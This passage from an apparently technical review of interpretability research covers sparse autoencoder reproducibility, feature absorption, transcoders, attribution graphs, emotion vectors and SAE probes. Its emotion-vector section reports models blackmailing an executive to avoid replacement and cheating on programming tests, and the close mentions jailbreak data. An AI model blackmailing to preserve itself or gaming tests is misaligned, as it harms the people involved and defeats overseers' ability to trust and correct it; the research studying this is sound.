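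Agreement also depends on how the autoencoder is designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced agreement, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders did. Shi and colleagues review a study by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the features in a small GPT-2 dictionary had a matching direction in a second run. That dictionary had only 3,072 features, and the comparison did not use encoder weights.

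Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used many more runs to estimate how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction at least 0.7 similar to it. Features reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, but few were close to this average. Many appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

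Stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%, were active on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

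The labels differed too, with "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable features were therefore more often labelled as fragments of words, and stable ones as larger units of language.

Two dictionaries can span the same part of activation space even when none of their directions match. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The directions in each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three dimensions. But the highest similarity between a direction in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so no features match at the threshold of 0.7.

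Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the unstable features. Their individual directions changed between runs, but the space they covered was largely the same. This agreement is loose, because the unstable directions spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions by their measure. We can infer little about what any one feature means from the fact that two runs share such a large space.

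The findings also suggest a way to build a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

Dictionaries that start from the same seed can look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between them may come partly from the shared seed. The risk is greater if directions tend to stay near their starting values, as they did early in the training run that Korznikov and colleagues examined.

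### "Starts with S" and "short"

Even a feature that appears in every run can fail to fire on some cases its label covers. Shi and colleagues describe an example that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary feature seemed to represent words that start with S and matched a supervised probe well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases found). But it did not fire on the word "short", and a separate feature for that word fired instead.

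Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" feature had taken over the spelling information by removing it while the model was identifying the word's first letter. The correct letter's score, measured against the average wrong letter, fell by more than 6 points, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When they deleted only the part of the "short" feature that lay along the probe's direction for S, removing the feature no longer had this effect, which shows that the "short" feature had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

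Absorption can develop gradually without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" along perpendicular directions a and c, both of length 1. The word "sun" has the activation a, and "short" has a + c. The dictionary can move a share δ of the general direction into the specific feature:

a + c = (1 − δ)a + (c + δa)

The general feature now has strength 1 − δ on "short". The new direction c + δa has length √(1 + δ²), so after rescaling it to length 1, the specific feature has strength √(1 + δ²). The L1 penalty on "short" is proportional to the sum of the two strengths:

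(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This sum is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when δ is 0.5, and 1.41 when δ is 1, where the general feature no longer fires on "short". Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the sum for "sun" remains 1. Training can therefore move from the correct pair of features to the absorbed pair while lowering the loss at every step.

Features can also split when there is no finer structure for the new features to represent. Makelov and colleagues studied artificial data drawn from two clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Seeing a broad feature divide in a wider dictionary therefore does not establish that the network makes the same distinctions.

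### A constraint on optimal dictionaries

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) treats absorption and splitting as consequences of the training objective. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, unit-length directions, non-negative strengths and an encoder that can find the best strengths. Under these assumptions, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is active only when another feature is active, unless the two have the same direction.

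A version for two features follows from rewriting their contribution to the reconstruction. Let the general feature have direction a and strength p, and let the specific one have direction c and strength q. Let m be the average of q over all inputs, θ the angle between a and c, and v the highest value of q on inputs where p is zero. For any small positive number ε,

pa + qc = (p − εq + εv)a + q(c + εa) − εva

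The last term is the same for every input, so the decoder's fixed vector can absorb it. If ε is small enough, the new strength of the general feature, p − εq + εv, is never negative, because q is at most v where p is zero, and a small change cannot push the strength below zero where p is positive. The rewritten dictionary is therefore allowed, and it gives exactly the same reconstructions as the original.

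The penalty does change. The average strength of the general feature rises by ε(v − m), which is a fall if v is smaller than m. The vector c + εa has length of about 1 + ε cos θ, so rescaling it to length 1 raises the average strength of the specific feature by about εm cos θ. The total change is

ε(v − m + m cos θ)

If this is negative, the original dictionary was not optimal. Every optimal dictionary must therefore satisfy

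v ≥ m(1 − cos θ)

If "short" never fires without "starts with S", v is 0, and the condition holds only if cos θ is 1, which makes the two directions identical. In the absorbed dictionary, "short" fires while the general feature is off, so v is positive and the condition is easy to satisfy. Splitting has the same effect, because it replaces a general feature with several that don't fire together. So if a dictionary lacks a general feature, that is weak evidence that the network lacks it too.

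Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features on text like the training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. A feature that responded to French loan words in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a feature for words such as "as" and "like" was. Violations can thus indicate that a dictionary is unsuited to the data. Passing the test means less, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. A pair of features can satisfy it if the specific feature fires strongly enough without the other on a single input.

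Widening the dictionary doesn't stop splitting under this objective. If an input activates two features with different directions, a new feature in the direction of their combined contribution can give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty, just as the penalty on "short" was 1.41 with one feature and 2 with two. With unlimited features, an optimal dictionary can have a separate feature for each input. Fewer are enough if many inputs lie along the same lines from the decoder's fixed vector.

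### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

The atomic theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the embeddings of 90 million texts.

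Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and each direction could have only one partner in each comparison. Of the 4,096 directions in a medium-sized dictionary, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. Comparing the features' activity across texts instead of their directions gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist in the larger dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

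Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 16,384 features on different datasets, such as one drawn from Wikipedia-based sources and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across pairs of datasets. In the same comparison, principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, produced at most 15% matches, with a median of 1%. If the overlap came only from similar statistics in the datasets, principal components should have matched more often too.

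The third test was whether a general feature that had been lost to splitting would return in a larger dictionary. The table covers the features that best matched inputs beginning with "a" in three Gemini dictionaries. It gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning on which each feature fired.

| Dictionary features | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
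| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary with 2,048 features had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each mixed the specific direction with the general one for "a". In the largest dictionary, the general feature again covered nearly all cases, alongside the specific features. Across three kinds of hierarchy (word beginnings, places and species), the features matched the known categories best in the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

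However, the larger dictionaries also had 128 features active at a time, while the smaller ones had 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the temporary loss of the "a" feature disappeared. In this case, the tight limit on active features seems to have caused the splitting, and extra width alone might not have repaired it.

This result is compatible with Dorrell's conclusion that splitting can continue without end. An L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, so it favours a combined feature whenever one is available. TopK adds no penalty for a second active feature if it fits within the limit on active features. The atomic theory also excludes dictionaries with nearly parallel directions, including a dictionary with one entry for every input.

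### Why the percentages differ

The 30% and 70% figures measure different things. Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries retain 70% of a small dictionary's features, or about 2,900 features, equal to 2% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama, about 39,000, reappear in another of the same size. A large dictionary has many more rare features, which are usually the hardest to reproduce.

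Autoencoders trained on artificial data recovered mainly the most common features, which fits this explanation. But frequency is not the whole explanation, since Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched features that fired more often than the average shared one.

The matching rules also differ. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule, requiring a feature's encoder weights and its direction to lead to the same partner, while Peng and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only directions in their main tests. The algorithm for pairing features matters less. Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches whether they let several features share a partner or gave each feature its own. When Peng and colleagues counted only unambiguous matches between datasets, the range moved from 26–59% to 25–57%.

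Sparsity is harder to account for because it affects agreement and accuracy differently. On Pythia, dictionaries with fewer active features agreed more between seeds, but a tighter limit on active features also tends to increase absorption, according to the studies that Shi and colleagues review. Two runs can therefore agree because the same limit pushed both towards the same mixed features. A researcher who chose the sparsity setting with the highest agreement could end up with a dictionary that is consistent between seeds but contains the wrong features.

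The dictionaries were also trained on different kinds of data. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. The dictionaries for Pythia, Llama and GPT-2 use activations for individual tokens, taken while the model is still computing its answer. These activations may contain many short-lived quantities with no simple description. Peng and colleagues propose testing their predictions on language model activations next. Until someone does, the 70% figure is evidence about text embeddings, and the lower agreement between seeds is more direct evidence about the language models that most dictionary research examines.

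## From features to behaviour through interventions and circuits

A feature that appears in every training run may still have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, researchers change the feature while the model is running and measure how the output changes. They then try to trace how the effect reaches the output, because a feature explains an answer only if it is part of the computation that normally produces that answer.

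### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature from an activation. If the feature has strength f and direction d, the new activation is

x′ = x − fd

and the model computes its remaining layers from x′. Everything else in the activation stays in place, including the part that the dictionary failed to rebuild. Steering adds a chosen amount α of a direction, whether or not the feature was active:

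x′ = x + αd

To measure the effect, researchers usually look at the model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3 means one token is about 20 times as likely as the other. Measuring logits can reveal that a feature contributes to an answer even when changing the feature doesn't change the answer.

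Ablation can miss a feature's role if the model has the same information elsewhere, as in Jiang's example of a layer that writes one number twice. Steering can suggest a role that the feature doesn't normally have, because it often uses strengths that never occur in normal text. In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they set them to negative multiples of their original strength. Reversing the sign of a feature that promoted continuing an acronym with the letter A barely changed the output, but multiplying the feature by −5 had an effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a larger change has to make up for the missing part.

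### Estimating effects with attribution

Ablating a million features one at a time takes a million runs of the model. Attribution estimates all the effects from one run and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. A feature's gradient here is the rate at which the output changes when the feature's strength changes slightly. Multiplying this gradient by the feature's strength estimates how much the output would fall without the feature.

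Suppose three features have strengths z1 = 2, z2 = 1 and z3 = 0.5, and the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is

y = 3 × ReLU(z1 + z2 − 2) + z3

The logit difference is then 3.5.

| Feature | Strength | Gradient | Attribution | Actual fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| z2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| z3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Attribution overestimates the first feature's effect by a factor of two because it treats the output as falling at a constant rate as z1 decreases. But the ReLU reaches zero when z1 falls to 1, and reducing z1 further has no effect.

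Attribution can also miss a feature. Suppose the output is z1 + z2, capped at 1, and both features have strength 1. A small change in either feature has no effect, so both attributions are zero. Ablating either feature alone also has no effect, but ablating both reduces the output from 1 to 0. Researchers therefore use attribution to choose which features to test, then ablate those features individually and in groups.

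### Dictionaries built from labels

An intervention can show that a dictionary feature affects an answer, but not whether a better dictionary would have separated the relevant information more cleanly. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a reference for this comparison. They used indirect object identification, the task from Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The model completes a sentence about Mary and John in which one name appears twice, and the right answer is the other name. GPT-2 Small does this well, giving the right name a logit about 3.3 higher on average than the repeated one.

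Wang and colleagues had already traced the attention heads that GPT-2 uses for this task. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token to another. Some detect the repeated name and its position, and others use this information to copy the remaining name to the end. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each sentence by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

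The dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the right name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. The dictionary rebuilds an activation by adding three of these directions to the overall average. To change the right name from John to Mary, a researcher subtracts the John direction and adds the Mary direction.

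The first test, approximation, has two parts. One replaces the activations with their reconstructions and checks whether GPT-2 can still do the task. The other keeps only the average activation and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, GPT-2 should do as badly as it would with the average alone. Ordinary autoencoders with an L1 penalty did well on both parts when trained on sentences from the task, but not when trained on general web text.

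The control test edits an attribute by removing one dictionary feature from the activation and adding another. A search picks the two features that bring the activation closest to the activation from the matching sentence with the other name. The edit succeeds if GPT-2 then predicts the same token as when the researchers copy in that sentence's real activation. They also measure how much of the original reconstruction the edit removes. Without this measure, a dictionary with one feature for every combination of names and positions, about 100,000 in all, would get a perfect score because each edit would replace the whole activation.

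The first version of the paper, from 2024, concluded that sparse autoencoders could not match the labelled dictionary at control. The 2025 version partly reversed this conclusion after tests of newer designs. TopK autoencoders came close to the labelled dictionary, as did gated autoencoders, which decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Both did best when the search could use any active features, and less well when the researchers had to choose features by how well they matched the attribute's label. The features that control an attribute are therefore not always the ones that describe it best.

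The third test, for interpretability, compared the sentences on which each feature fired with sets a person could describe, such as all sentences with a given name. Many features matched such a set with an F1 score above 0.8. The 2024 version also reports a failure it calls occlusion, in which the autoencoder tended to learn features only for the larger of two relevant concepts, even when their sizes within the activation differed only slightly.

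The good results for control came from favourable conditions. The autoencoders were trained only on task sentences, and the TopK version had exactly three active features, matching the number of attributes. Someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour would not know what the attributes are or how many there are. Still, the result shows that training without labels can separate variables that a network uses, at least on a narrow task with a known structure.

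### Transcoders and replacement models

Makelov and colleagues could rely on an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 does the task. Without one, researchers have to work out how features affect each other, and sparse autoencoders make this hard. Each autoencoder describes the activation at one point in the network, but there is an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, between two such points. The MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active.

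A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of describing the activations around it. It reads the MLP's input, computes a few active features and uses them to predict the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + ... + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

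Here x_ℓ is the activation that enters layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths at that layer, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of its MLP. The matrix E_ℓ is used to compute a_ℓ from x_ℓ, and each D contains the directions that features from one layer write to another. Training minimises the squared errors over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

Replacing each MLP's output with the predicted output gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention heads. For a research model with 18 layers, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

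To study a single prompt, the researchers build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head draws from each token, and hold these attention patterns fixed, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. They also add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the replacement model's prediction of it. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but only because the researchers have added back what the replacement model missed.

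The next step is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of the local model influence one another. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the added errors and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the strength of the source and w is the weight that connects it to the target. The values of all edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 1.2 from a Texas feature, 0.5 from a feature for capitals and 0.3 from errors. Its input is 2, and 15% of this has no explanation.

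Unlike the attributions in the ReLU example, these direct contributions are exact within the local model, because no other nonlinear step lies between the two features. Effects that pass through several features are still estimates, since each feature has its own threshold.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. They must then group features with similar roles by hand, because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model, completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

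### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

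In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that does not pass through Texas, so the model seems to use the shortcut and the route through Texas at once.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

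Some of the agreement between graph and experiment follows from the method. The researchers keep the attention patterns fixed and, in the layers where they intervene, hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values, so direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. The informative results are the effects further along the path and the change in the final answer. "Sacramento" is good evidence because a model that relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to give that answer.

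In another case, when the model wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active at the line break, before the second line began. Steering these features changed the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break, which supports the proposal that the model plans the rhyme there. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

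More detailed predictions can fail. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem to be real, but knowing them was not enough to predict this answer.

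Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Other researchers can look for further cases in open models using the public library for building attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

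### Errors that grow from layer to layer

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. These figures are averages over layers, and they understate how much of the path from prompt to answer is missing, because an explanation has to trace that path through several layers.

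In one example graph for the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 0.80, meaning that features and tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes and errors supplied the rest. But the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens, was only 0.61. Losses compound across steps, so if each step preserves 80% of the influence, two steps preserve 64% and four preserve 41%.

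This is why shorter paths help. Ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, scored 0.78 for completeness on the same prompt but only 0.37 for replacement. In another example, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders.

The local replacement model adds these errors back at their values for the original prompt, so it matches the real model until someone changes a feature. In the real model, the parts that the features miss would also respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the results. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better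 but were, if anything, slightly worse on this test.

The graphs were more reliable over short distances. For 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on features further along. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects (1 would mean a perfect match in ordering). An attribution graph is therefore a reasonable guide to which features to test, but it stands in poorly for the original model when an effect passes through many layers.

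On some prompts, the errors obscure almost all of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When the model was asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that fires on tokens after "(b)", but it did not show how the model had picked the right option, because that depended on which tokens the attention heads selected.

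Even perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that a transcoder captures the original model's mechanism. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, ordinary transcoders found Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, which removed this mutual reinforcement from the graph. If the original model does use repeated reinforcement, the shorter, more readable graph misrepresents how it works.

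### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can also study a direction's effects without tracing the whole circuit. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) does this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and used its activations to find a direction, or emotion vector, for each word. The study started from named concepts and, as *Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B* notes, did not test whether an unsupervised dictionary would find the same structure.

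The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors mostly represented the emotion relevant to the current passage, such as a story character's emotion, rather than a lasting mood.

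The researchers then tested whether the vectors influence behaviour. In one set of scenarios, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

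The same two vectors affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without doing the task. Steering towards "desperate" increased this cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning remained composed and showed no sign of the vector's influence.

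### Directions that the model does not normally use

The emotion vectors are active when the behaviour occurs, and adding them changes the behaviour, but this does not prove that the model normally uses them. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for French texts and 0 for others, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every real text, but if it were positive, later layers would make the model write in French. The direction (1, 1) detects French texts, and adding it makes the model write in French, but the model does not use this direction to choose its language on real texts.

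Replacing the whole activation exposes the mistake. If a researcher copies the activation of a French text into a run on an English one, the first entry changes from 0 to 1, the second stays at 0, and the output does not change. The control test by Makelov and colleagues makes this check by comparing every edit with the effect of copying in a real activation. An edit that worked through the unused second entry would fail the test, because it would change the output when the real activation did not.

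A direction can also be part of the normal computation and have the wrong label. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts? (2026)* raises this objection to the emotion study. Desperate characters in stories tend to face severe constraints and have few options, so the "desperate" vector may represent these circumstances instead of an emotion. Steering would increase blackmail in either case, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations. A better test would use stories in which only the circumstances or only the emotion is present, such as one about a character who calmly faces the same constraints.

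*World Properties without World Models (2026)* questions the evidence that the vectors represent emotion concepts rather than words. In the emotion study, the model had to write stories without using the emotion's name or its synonyms. The paper repeated this procedure with twelve emotions and new stories, but replaced the language model's activations with averages of fixed word vectors, which don't depend on context. These averages identified the right emotion for between 41% and 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Ordinary vocabulary therefore reveals much of a story's emotion even when the emotion isn't named. The result weakens the evidence from reading emotions in the stories, but it doesn't address the steering experiments.

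An experiment on a smaller model gives some support to the steering result. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, Gemma 3 12B, an open model, chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt. Standard steering methods had little effect when applied to the direction that best revealed the model's choice, but steering along a nearby direction for "desperate versus calm" could make blackmail more or less frequent.

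### Predicting which features will steer

If researchers understand a feature's role, they should be able to predict what intervening on it will do. The texts that activate a feature are often a poor basis for such predictions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder features that both respond to green things and directly promote words related to green. Both are active when a model reads the question "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting the first has no effect on the answer, while inhibiting the second changes it from "green" to "red".

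The two features differ in which other features they influence. The first connects mainly to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. The second connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the first feature would matter for a question about codes. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

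To find such connections, the researchers start with the weight V between two features, which measures how well the directions that one feature writes match the direction that the other reads. Many large weights between features have no effect in practice because the two are never active together. The researchers therefore adjust the weight by how the features behave on real text:

adjusted weight = V × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

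Here a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and the target. Suppose V is 0.5, the target is active on ten tokens with strength 1, and the source is active on four of these with strength 2. The ratio is 8/10, so the adjusted weight is 0.4. If the two features are never active on the same token, the adjusted weight is zero.

For a broader test, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

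| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most strongly | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than chance at identifying the feature that mattered. Information about connections helped, but ten groups are a small sample, the remaining errors are large, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

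The researchers also applied the method to Claude Haiku 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while steering the others did not. This is better evidence than a steering result alone, because the feature's connections on ordinary text had already distinguished it from the others.

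The adjusted weight is less useful for features that suppress others. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero even when the real influence is strong. These connections can be very important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features that would otherwise make the model say it cannot answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

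## Comparisons with simpler methods on concepts known in advance

A researcher who can already name a concept, such as harmful intent, can train a probe on labelled examples to detect it, or write a prompt to steer the model. Training a dictionary takes far more compute than either. For concepts known in advance, a dictionary is therefore worth training only if it detects them more accurately or gives better control over the model's output.

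### Why a few features might work better than a dense probe

A probe that uses the whole activation, often called a dense probe, has thousands of weights and can easily overfit. If an activation has more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even random ones. Picking a single feature from a dictionary makes overfitting less likely. Suppose a researcher has 20 labelled texts and looks for one feature, out of 16,384, that fires on every positive example and on no negative one. If the labels are random, the chance that any feature matches them is at most 16,384/2^20, or 1 in 64. A match is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but the method works only if the dictionary contains a suitable feature.

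Researchers expected a similar benefit when the test data differ from the training data. A dense probe can combine many small correlations that hold only in the training data. A probe on a few meaningful features can pick up fewer of these, and a person can read the features' labels and discard features that look irrelevant.

### A test on 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested these expectations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

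Five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours (which predicts from the labels of the most similar training examples), boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

With this many methods and tasks, SAE probes will sometimes win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the best method for each task on validation data, scored it on separate test data, and compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The SAE probe would be chosen for its higher validation score, and the test score would fall from 0.89 to 0.87.

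With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this, because a dictionary loses some information and a dense probe has enough data to learn from. They intended the harder conditions to favour the dictionary.

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
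| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed data | Eight tasks with, for example, translated texts or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

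One of the changed-data tasks shows how a feature with an accurate label can fail. A feature for mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the feature's AUROC dropped to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet worked across languages.

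An earlier Anthropic study had found that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each feature's highest strength over all tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added to the baselines an attention probe that also used every token. In a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline.

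Dictionary features helped find errors in the datasets. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature fired on many ungrammatical sentences that had been mislabelled as grammatical. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but on sentences where a majority of three language models disagreed with the original label, the single feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often.

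### Harmful intent and DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test in 2025 on one practically important concept, whether a user's request is harmful. Their training data contained harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. To test on data that differed from the training data, they used requests from other sources with other jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

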